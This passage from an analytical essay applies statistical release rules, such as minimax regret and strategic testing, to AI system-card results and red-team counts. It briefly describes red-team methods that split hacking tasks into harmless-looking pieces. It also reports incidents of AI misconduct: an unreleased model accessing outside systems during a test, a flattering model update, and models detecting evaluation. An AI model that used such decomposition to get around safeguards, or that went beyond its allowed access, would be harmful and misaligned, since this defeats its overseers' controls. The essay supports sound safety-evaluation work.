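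The problem can also arise when some evidence is more relevant than the rest. In another of Lim and Park's examples, a government has two studies of a policy from elsewhere, both with a standard error of 1. The effect at home could differ from the effect in the first study by up to 2 and from that in the second by up to 1. The minimax-regret rule uses only the second study. If the first estimate is 5 and the second is −0.05, a government following the rule rejects the policy, even though the first study alone suggests an effect at home of at least 1.04. A developer could make the same mistake by relying only on the test suite that most resembles real use and ignoring strong results from another.

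Lim and Park propose criteria that avoid the inconsistency. The decision-maker says in advance which set of beliefs, such as a confidence range, it will use after each possible result, and then minimises the worst-case regret over that set. After 100 clean tests, the 95% range for the billing model's harm rate is about 0 to 0.03, so the developer would release it with probability 0.034. A harmless model would then stay unreleased 97% of the time, so the rule's maximum regret is at least 0.00097, compared with 0.00077 for the rule fixed in advance. The developer would still want to follow this rule after 100 clean tests, but it loses most of the benefit of testing.

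### Averages and a single release

Minimax regret averages over the samples a red team might draw, but a developer tests a model once and may be unable to withdraw it after release. A company that publishes a model's weights, for example, cannot recall them, so a low average over hypothetical repetitions may seem irrelevant.

An average can still be a reasonable guide to a single decision. A model with a harm rate of 0.011 has a 33% chance of passing 100 tests, and that chance matters even if the developer runs the tests only once. But the average doesn't show how much the outcome varies, which is the reason to use squared regret or a risk-averse measure of welfare.

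The developer could instead look at a high percentile of regret across samples. If it releases on a clean sheet, it will release a model with a harm rate of 0.029 slightly more than 5% of the time. The 95th percentile of regret for that model is therefore 0.028, or $14 a conversation. If the developer always withholds, its regret is never more than 0.001. With 100 tests, no rule does better on this measure. To reduce the 95th percentile of regret for a harmless model, the developer would have to release at least 95% of the time after a clean sheet, which would release very harmful models too often.

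Guggenberger and colleagues found that the data can also be useless to a planner who cares about a quantile of the outcomes themselves. If the planner has samples from two treatments and outcomes range from 0 to 1, every rule has a maximum regret of 1, so every rule is a minimax-regret rule, including one that ignores the data. The same holds if outcomes can only be success or failure. If the standard treatment's quantile is already known, the planner minimises maximum regret by always using the new treatment when that quantile is below one half, and by using any rule when it is exactly one half.

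Quantiles are also a poor way to measure rare harms. If every use is either harmless or harmful, the 10th-percentile use is harmless for any model with a harm rate below 10%. By that measure, a model that discloses someone's details in one conversation out of 20 is as good as a model that never does.

### Which harm rates are possible?

Minimax regret doesn't need a prior, but the developer still has to decide which harm rates to consider possible, and Manski accepts that this choice is subjective. If all 100 tests of the billing model are clean, ruling out harm rates above 0.01 leaves the release probability at 0.23. Lowering the cutoff to 0.005 raises the probability to 0.29, and lowering it to 0.002 raises it to 0.55. The release probability therefore depends on whether the developer considers rates near 0.005 possible, but not on whether they consider a rate of one half possible.

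A range is easier to defend than a full prior because the developer doesn't have to say how likely each rate is, but it is also cruder. If the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the rate is above 0.002, it has to either count such rates in full or leave them out, whereas a Bayesian could give them a weight of 1%.

The choice matters even more when the tests don't cover all use. If they might miss all of it, because the developer won't assume any link between the tests and real use, minimax regret ignores the results, which is what Savage objected to in maximin. Stoye calls this unsettling, and concludes that maximin's tendency to ignore data may not be the most compelling argument for preferring minimax regret.

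### Giving wrong releases more weight

Some people think that releasing a bad model is worse than withholding an equally good one, even when the calculated losses are the same. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, studies rules that treat the two kinds of regret differently. If the developer multiplies the regret from wrong release by K, the release probability after a clean sheet becomes

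d = p*/(K × A + p*),

where A is still the point-estimate rule's maximum regret from wrong release. For the billing model with 100 tests, d falls from 0.23 to 0.09 when K is 3, and to 0.03 when K is 10. At K = 10, the developer withholds a harmless model 97% of the time, so the tests hardly affect its decision.

Justifying conventional significance tests in this way would require very large weights. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, reports that with normally distributed data, a one-sided 5% test corresponds to a weight K of 102, and a 1% test to a K of 970. A weight of 3, which Tetenov uses as an example of loss aversion, corresponds to a 34% test. The weights are so large because regret gives little importance to mistakes near the threshold, where significance tests are strictest.

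The developer also risks counting the same harm twice, because the cost of a harm, L, already makes wrong releases expensive. Raising L from $500 to $5,000 with no extra weight also gives a release probability, d, of about 0.03, so at 100 tests the two adjustments have about the same effect. A company that makes both for the same reason lowers d to 0.003. With enough tests the adjustments lead to different decisions, because raising L lowers the tolerable rate to one in 10,000, while raising the weight, K, leaves it at one in 1,000.

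An extra weight makes more sense for a cost that comes from having made the wrong decision, such as a loss of public trust. Even then, the company should check whether L already includes part of that cost.

### When the applicant knows more than the regulator

No opponent sets the harm rate to defeat the developer, but a company seeking approval may act strategically. Tetenov uses this strategic behaviour to explain why a regulator might reasonably insist on strict tests.

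In Tetenov's model, the applicant knows whether its product is good and the regulator doesn't. The regulator first commits to an approval rule. The applicant then decides whether to pay for a trial, and gains from approval even if the product is bad. It will run the trial only if its chance of approval times its gain exceeds the cost. The regulator can therefore deter every applicant with a bad product by keeping the chance of approving one below

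cost of the trial / applicant's gain from approval.

This is the error rate of a significance test, but the applicant's incentives set the level instead of convention. It also makes maximin less extreme. When applicants choose whether to apply, a maximin regulator can approve good products because the rule deters applicants with bad ones. Repeating the trial doesn't help an applicant with a bad product, since each attempt costs more than the applicant can expect to gain from it.

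Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates the level for late-stage drug trials. An average trial cost $119.2 million and an average approval was worth about $802 million, which gives a level of 14.9%. For the top tenth of drugs by sales, the level is 2.7%.

Testing an AI model can cost a company far less than it gains from approval. Suppose a regulator has to approve the billing model, the company would save $500,000, and customers would bear the full cost of any disclosures. If the regulator approves any model that shows no harm in 100 tests at $1 each, a company whose model has a harm rate of 0.011 can spend $100 for a 33% chance at $500,000, so it will apply. With 2,995 tests, a model at the tolerable rate still has a 5% chance of approval, which is worth $25,000 to the company and costs $2,995. The company has no financial reason to submit such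 a model once the regulator requires about 4,700 tests, because the tests then cost more than the chance of approval is worth.

Complete deterrence may be stricter than necessary. At 2,995 tests, the only bad models still worth submitting have harm rates slightly above the tolerable rate, and approving them does little damage. Tetenov proves that a regulator with a prior always sets a lower standard than the fully deterrent test. The two standards converge as the regulator becomes more certain that applicants' products are bad. Tetenov argues that such pessimism can be reasonable because bad ideas are almost free to produce. This is less true of large AI models, which are expensive to train, but once a company has paid for the training, it has a strong incentive to seek approval even for a model it suspects is bad.

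Instead of changing the test, the regulator could change the company's incentives by making it pay the full $500 for each disclosure. The company would then lose money by releasing a model with an intolerable harm rate, so the regulator would have less need for a strict standard. This would work only if someone detected the disclosures and the company could pay.

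## How do developers decide today, and could either rule be applied to what they report?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide on release mainly by judgement. They compare a new model with earlier ones, check whether it has reached capability thresholds defined in words, and look for severe failures. Anthropic publishes many harm rates, but it doesn't publish tolerable rates alongside them and usually omits the number of tests. Anyone willing to assume a tolerable rate can apply the point-estimate rule to these figures. The minimax-regret rule also needs the number of tests, which only a few published results include.

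### What a system card reports

Both companies publish a system card with each major model, a document describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards against dangerous work in fields such as biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards.

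The table shows some of the card's results as failure rates. The first column of results is for the model when other companies' software uses it, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation). The second is for Anthropic's own website, which uses a system prompt. Neither includes the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

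| Test of Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, 16 policy areas | 5.33% ± 0.73 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |
| Child safety, single harmful requests | 0.10% ± 0.15 | 0.02% ± 0.05 |
| Child safety, whole conversations | 16% ± 6 | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversations | 40% ± 14 | 6% ± 7 |

If the tolerable failure rate on a harmful request is 1%, a developer using the point-estimate rule would release the model on claude.ai but withhold it from customers who use no system prompt. At a tolerable rate of 0.1%, the developer would withhold both versions, and at 10% it would release both. The minimax-regret rule leads to the same decisions, because the error bars are narrow compared with the distance between the estimated and tolerable rates. The system prompt changes the failure rate by a factor of 11, so sampling error matters little here.

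This is a bigger worry for the conversations. The 16% ± 6 for child safety implies about 140 independent conversations if "±" marks a 95% interval, and about 37 if it marks one standard error. On claude.ai the same test found no failures. If it used the same number of conversations there and the tolerable failure rate is one in 1,000, the minimax-regret rule would release the model with probability 0.31 for 140 conversations and 0.10 for 37. The point-estimate rule would release it in both cases.

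Even knowing the number of conversations wouldn't be quite enough to apply either rule. For its new test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 between results within a scenario, the 160 conversations estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 84 independent ones would.

The grading also affects which loss a developer should use. Anthropic grades single requests conservatively, and many of the responses it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail. A developer that assigned each of these responses the same loss as detailed help with a crime would set the tolerable failure rate too low.

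### Better or worse than the last model

Anthropic mostly judges these rates against those of its earlier models. In conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time, compared with 54% for Mythos 5. Anthropic called the two models' overall performance in this area comparable, but that comparison doesn't establish whether 60% is good enough. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and encouraged companies building on it to add their own safeguards.

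Comparing a model with its predecessor does make sense if people would otherwise go on using the old one. Withholding the new model then has a harm rate too, and the tolerable rate becomes

old model's harm rate + (extra benefit per use)/L.

On single harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed 5.33% of the time and Fable 5 failed 3.06%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each failure costs $500, Fable 5.1 causes about 1.1 cents more harm per use, so releasing it is right if it is worth at least that much more per use than Fable 5. The share of harmful requests and the cost per failure are assumptions here, and the company would get the first from its traffic records.

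OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and is better at avoiding unnecessary refusals. A model that improves on both is preferable to its predecessor however serious the harm, so developers can rank the two without setting a tolerable rate of harm, but the ranking doesn't establish that either model's rate is tolerable.

Anthropic makes a related argument in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. It had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims), and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. This resembles the bounded-variation assumption, which limits how much a new model's harm rate can differ from a known model's. The weakness is that these differences can add up. If each model may be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, ten releases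 can add a full percentage point without any single comparison looking alarming.

### Results with a count

The best counts in the Fable 5.1 card come from outside testers. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards often mention such testers only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. It succeeded on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it considered usable as a weapon.

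The next table applies both rules to these results. The tolerable rates are assumptions and refer to attacks, not ordinary use. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, the grading is correct, and the harm rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Result | Assumed tolerable rate | Point-estimate rule | Minimax-regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, all queries: 2 of 200 | 0.1% | withhold | withhold |
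| | 1% | release | release with probability 0.15 |
| Harmful queries only: 0 of 100 | 0.1% | release | release with probability 0.23 |
| | 1% | release | release |
| Dual-use queries only: 2 of 100 | 0.1% | withhold | withhold |
| | 1% | withhold | withhold |
| 10a Labs: 0 of 6,700 | 0.1% | release | release |
| | 0.01% | release | release with probability 0.82 |
| | 0.001% | release | release with probability 0.16 |

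At a tolerable rate of 1%, the two rules usually lead to different decisions on Gray Swan's full set. The estimate is exactly 1%, so a developer using the point-estimate rule would release the model. That rule's maximum regret at this sample size is 24% of the tolerable rate. A developer using the minimax-regret rule would usually withhold the model after two successes, and that rule's maximum regret is 12% of the tolerable rate.

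Separating dual-use queries from plainly harmful ones matters more than the choice of rule. Useful help with a dual-use query probably does less harm on average, so the two kinds should have different tolerable rates. Pooling them produces a single figure of 1% that describes neither. A developer might well accept a 2% success rate on dual-use queries but require a rate far below 1% on harmful ones, and 100 tests with no successes are weak evidence of a rate that low.

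The 10a Labs result looks much stronger if its 6,700 tests were independent, since finding no harm would then give a 95% upper limit of about one in 2,200 on the rate of harm. But the prompts were partly manual, so they may amount to far fewer independent trials. If they came from 67 campaigns of 100 prompts each, the upper limit would be about 4% per campaign.

### When nobody agrees on the count

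Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with more than 6,500 requests. Its testers tried to reproduce working attacks on known software flaws and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one involved only finding and fixing a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Six of those sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only because the testers had a weaker AI model supply the critical steps.

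The number of harms is therefore 0, 4, 10 or 11, depending on who is counting. If the tolerable rate is one harm per 1,000 requests, a model at that rate would produce 6.5 harms on average in 6,500 requests. Under both rules, the developer would release the model if the count is 0 or 4 and withhold it if the count is 10 or 11. Requests within a session also depend on each other, so they can't be treated as 6,500 independent trials, and the card doesn't give the number of sessions.

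Anthropic counts none of the sessions as a working attack by Fable 5.1 alone. It also expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. If that is right, releasing the model adds little harm compared with withholding it. The claim could be tested by giving the same testers only a weaker model and the same number of hours.

### No critical jailbreak found

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic rates jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A critical jailbreak scores high on all four, and the company reports no evidence of one for Fable 5.1.

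Taken as a condition for release, this standard is the clean-sheet rule, whose main weakness is that a developer is more likely to pass by testing less. The minimax-regret rule corrects for this by releasing with a lower probability when there are fewer tests. Anthropic commissioned a good deal of testing, but the standard as worded doesn't require any particular amount.

The assumption that harm grows in proportion to use fits jailbreaks badly, because everyone can use a universal jailbreak once one person publishes it. The risk depends on whether one exists and whether outsiders will find it. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour of skilled effort has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Testers who spend 74 hours miss it 93% of the time, while attackers who spend 10,000 hours after release almost certainly find it.

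When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with no known universal jailbreak, CyberScoop noted that the company didn't specify whether testers had found partial ones, and that researchers had consistently jailbroken older models. A developer that based its prior on those earlier jailbreaks would give a clean result less weight.

OpenAI added to a change log for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It asks readers to weigh that absence together with the remaining failures, signs that the model had detected it was being evaluated, and the limits of its monitoring.

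### A wider safety margin

Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a "wider safety margin" against misuse for hacking, so its classifiers also block some harmless and borderline requests. Deciding whether to block a request is a release decision on a small scale. The classifier should block a request when the probability of harm is above the tolerable rate, and a wider margin means blocking at a lower probability.

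Several rules could lead to this decision. Anthropic cites the model's greater hacking ability, which raises L and so lowers the tolerable rate. It also mentions continuing work on the classifiers' robustness, and uncertainty about robustness is a reason for caution under minimax regret. Giving extra weight to wrong releases would also favor caution. Without numbers for the two kinds of error, an outsider can't tell which of these the company has in mind.

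The evidence counts against only one rule, maximin. A developer following maximin would have no reason to care about blocking harmless requests, but Anthropic measures these blocks and has worked to reduce them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August changes led Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026), published on 22 September, describes that model's wider margin as temporary.

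Starting strict and loosening later resembles the adaptive approval that Manski proposed for new drugs, but in Manski's scheme the change is based on evidence about the treatment's effects. The reported aim of the biology change was to reduce false positives. That is a good reason to loosen a safeguard only if the harm that gets through stays tolerable.

### Thresholds in words

For the most serious risks, both companies first assess what a model can do. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Reaching the threshold required stronger safeguards but didn't stop the release. The test results therefore help developers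 choose among several forms of release, each with its own harm rate and benefit.

Anthropic has a comparable threshold, CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It tested Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, by giving teams 16 hours to work on difficult scientific tasks with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the other. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

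Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but calls such judgements "a function of vibes", and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Under Wald's approach, Anthropic would have fixed that number before testing. Mowshowitz also thinks the judgements are right most of the time, and a good panel of experts may well outperform a formula based on one poorly chosen number. But without a stated rule, nobody can calculate how often the panel would be wrong or how bad the consequences would be.

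Developers report something closer to a number for the risk that AI will speed up AI research. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for this risk.

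If the line is at 2, someone acting on an estimate of 1.9 would treat it as uncrossed. Someone acting on the range could apply Manski's midpoint rule for a decision without data, assuming that the loss from a wrong decision grows at the same rate on both sides of 2. That person would treat the line as crossed if the midpoint of the range is above 2. With an upper end of 3, this happens whenever the lower end is above 1, meaning that AI is certain to have sped research up at least slightly.

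Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades severe and pervasive misalignment that testing has missed as "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". Expected harm is an average of possible harms, weighted by how likely the company believes each one is, so this is Bayesian reasoning without numbers. To turn it into a release decision, the company would have to put a probability on "very unlikely" and compare the expected harm with the benefit of release. If, for illustration, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and release is worth $10 billion, release is justified only if the model raises the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. Readers may disagree about whether "very unlikely" means a probability below 1%.

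### What European rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its July 2025 chapter on safety and security, signatories should set criteria for deciding whether a serious risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin when they apply them. The margin has to account for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The Code gives no size or formula for the margin, and it lets developers express their risk estimates qualitatively.

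A developer that only compares k/n with p* has no margin. The minimax-regret rule doesn't guarantee one either, because it gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. For example, after 999 tests of the billing model with one harm, a developer following the rule would release the model about 15% of the time, although the estimate is slightly above the tolerable rate. A developer that wanted a margin in every case could give wrong releases extra weight, or require the upper confidence limit to be below p*. Neither change would cover the other concerns in the Code, such as tests that fail to bring out a capability, unless the developer also widened the range of harm rates it considers possible.

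A company can also define the harm in more than one way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under EU law and overlaps with the company's Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Since L has to match the event that the testers count, the company might need two calculations for one set of tests.

### A release and a pause

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Automated tests had looked good and a small group of users had seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, and later called the decision to launch a mistake.

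Neither rule would have helped directly, because OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and so had no count to use. The user trial produced plenty of data, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can make people like them more. The testers' impression was the most relevant evidence available. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that testers have such doubts about 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Their doubts then triple the odds that an update is bad, which could easily outweigh a favourable result on a different question. A company could estimate its own percentages by recording what testers said about past updates.

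In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal hacking test, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes. Under both rules, a developer would stop after a single serious incident if a barely tolerable model would average far less than one in the whole sample. OpenAI also learned the cause, which a count of incidents doesn't include, and could change its containment before continuing.

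OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different precautions for research, staff use and public release. For training, the company has started work on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case could use either rule to get from a test result to a decision, as long as the company states the tolerable rate.

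### What a developer would have to publish

In a preliminary review, Kaur looked for usable counts in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result had both an exact number of harms and an exact number of tests. None of the documents reported how strongly the results of related tests depended on each other. At least one card has since included exact counts (Gray Swan's 2 of 200), but its headline rates still lack them.

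To fix this, Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each type of harm. Most of them serve other purposes, such as calculating statistical power, and the two rules need only some:

| Entry in the template | Point-estimate rule | Minimax-regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm, with the threat it represents | needed, to set L | needed, to set L |
| Unit of testing: prompt, campaign or repetition | needed | needed |
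| Number of harms and number of tests | only their ratio | both |
| Responses per prompt, and correlation between related tests | not used | needed |
| Success rates against acceptable and unacceptable models | not used | needed for adaptive campaigns |
| How closely the tests match real use | needed, but the rule ignores it | needed, to set the range of harm rates |

Kaur argues that a laboratory that runs an evaluation already has everything the template requires. That seems right for the counts but is less clear for the success rates, which require extra campaigns against other models.

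The template also leaves out inputs that a release decision needs. It has an entry for how much worse a wrong release is than an unnecessary delay, but not for the benefit of one use or the severity of one harm. It has no entry for how often the judge misses harms or flags harmless responses. It does have one for the distance between the test prompts and each kind of real use, but the calculation requires each kind's share of traffic instead.

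Kaur also wants developers to publicly register their sampling plan and decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy. For the two rules, this matters more than any single entry in the template, because a company that chooses its tolerable rate after seeing 2 successes in 200 can justify release by choosing 1% or withholding by choosing 0.9%.
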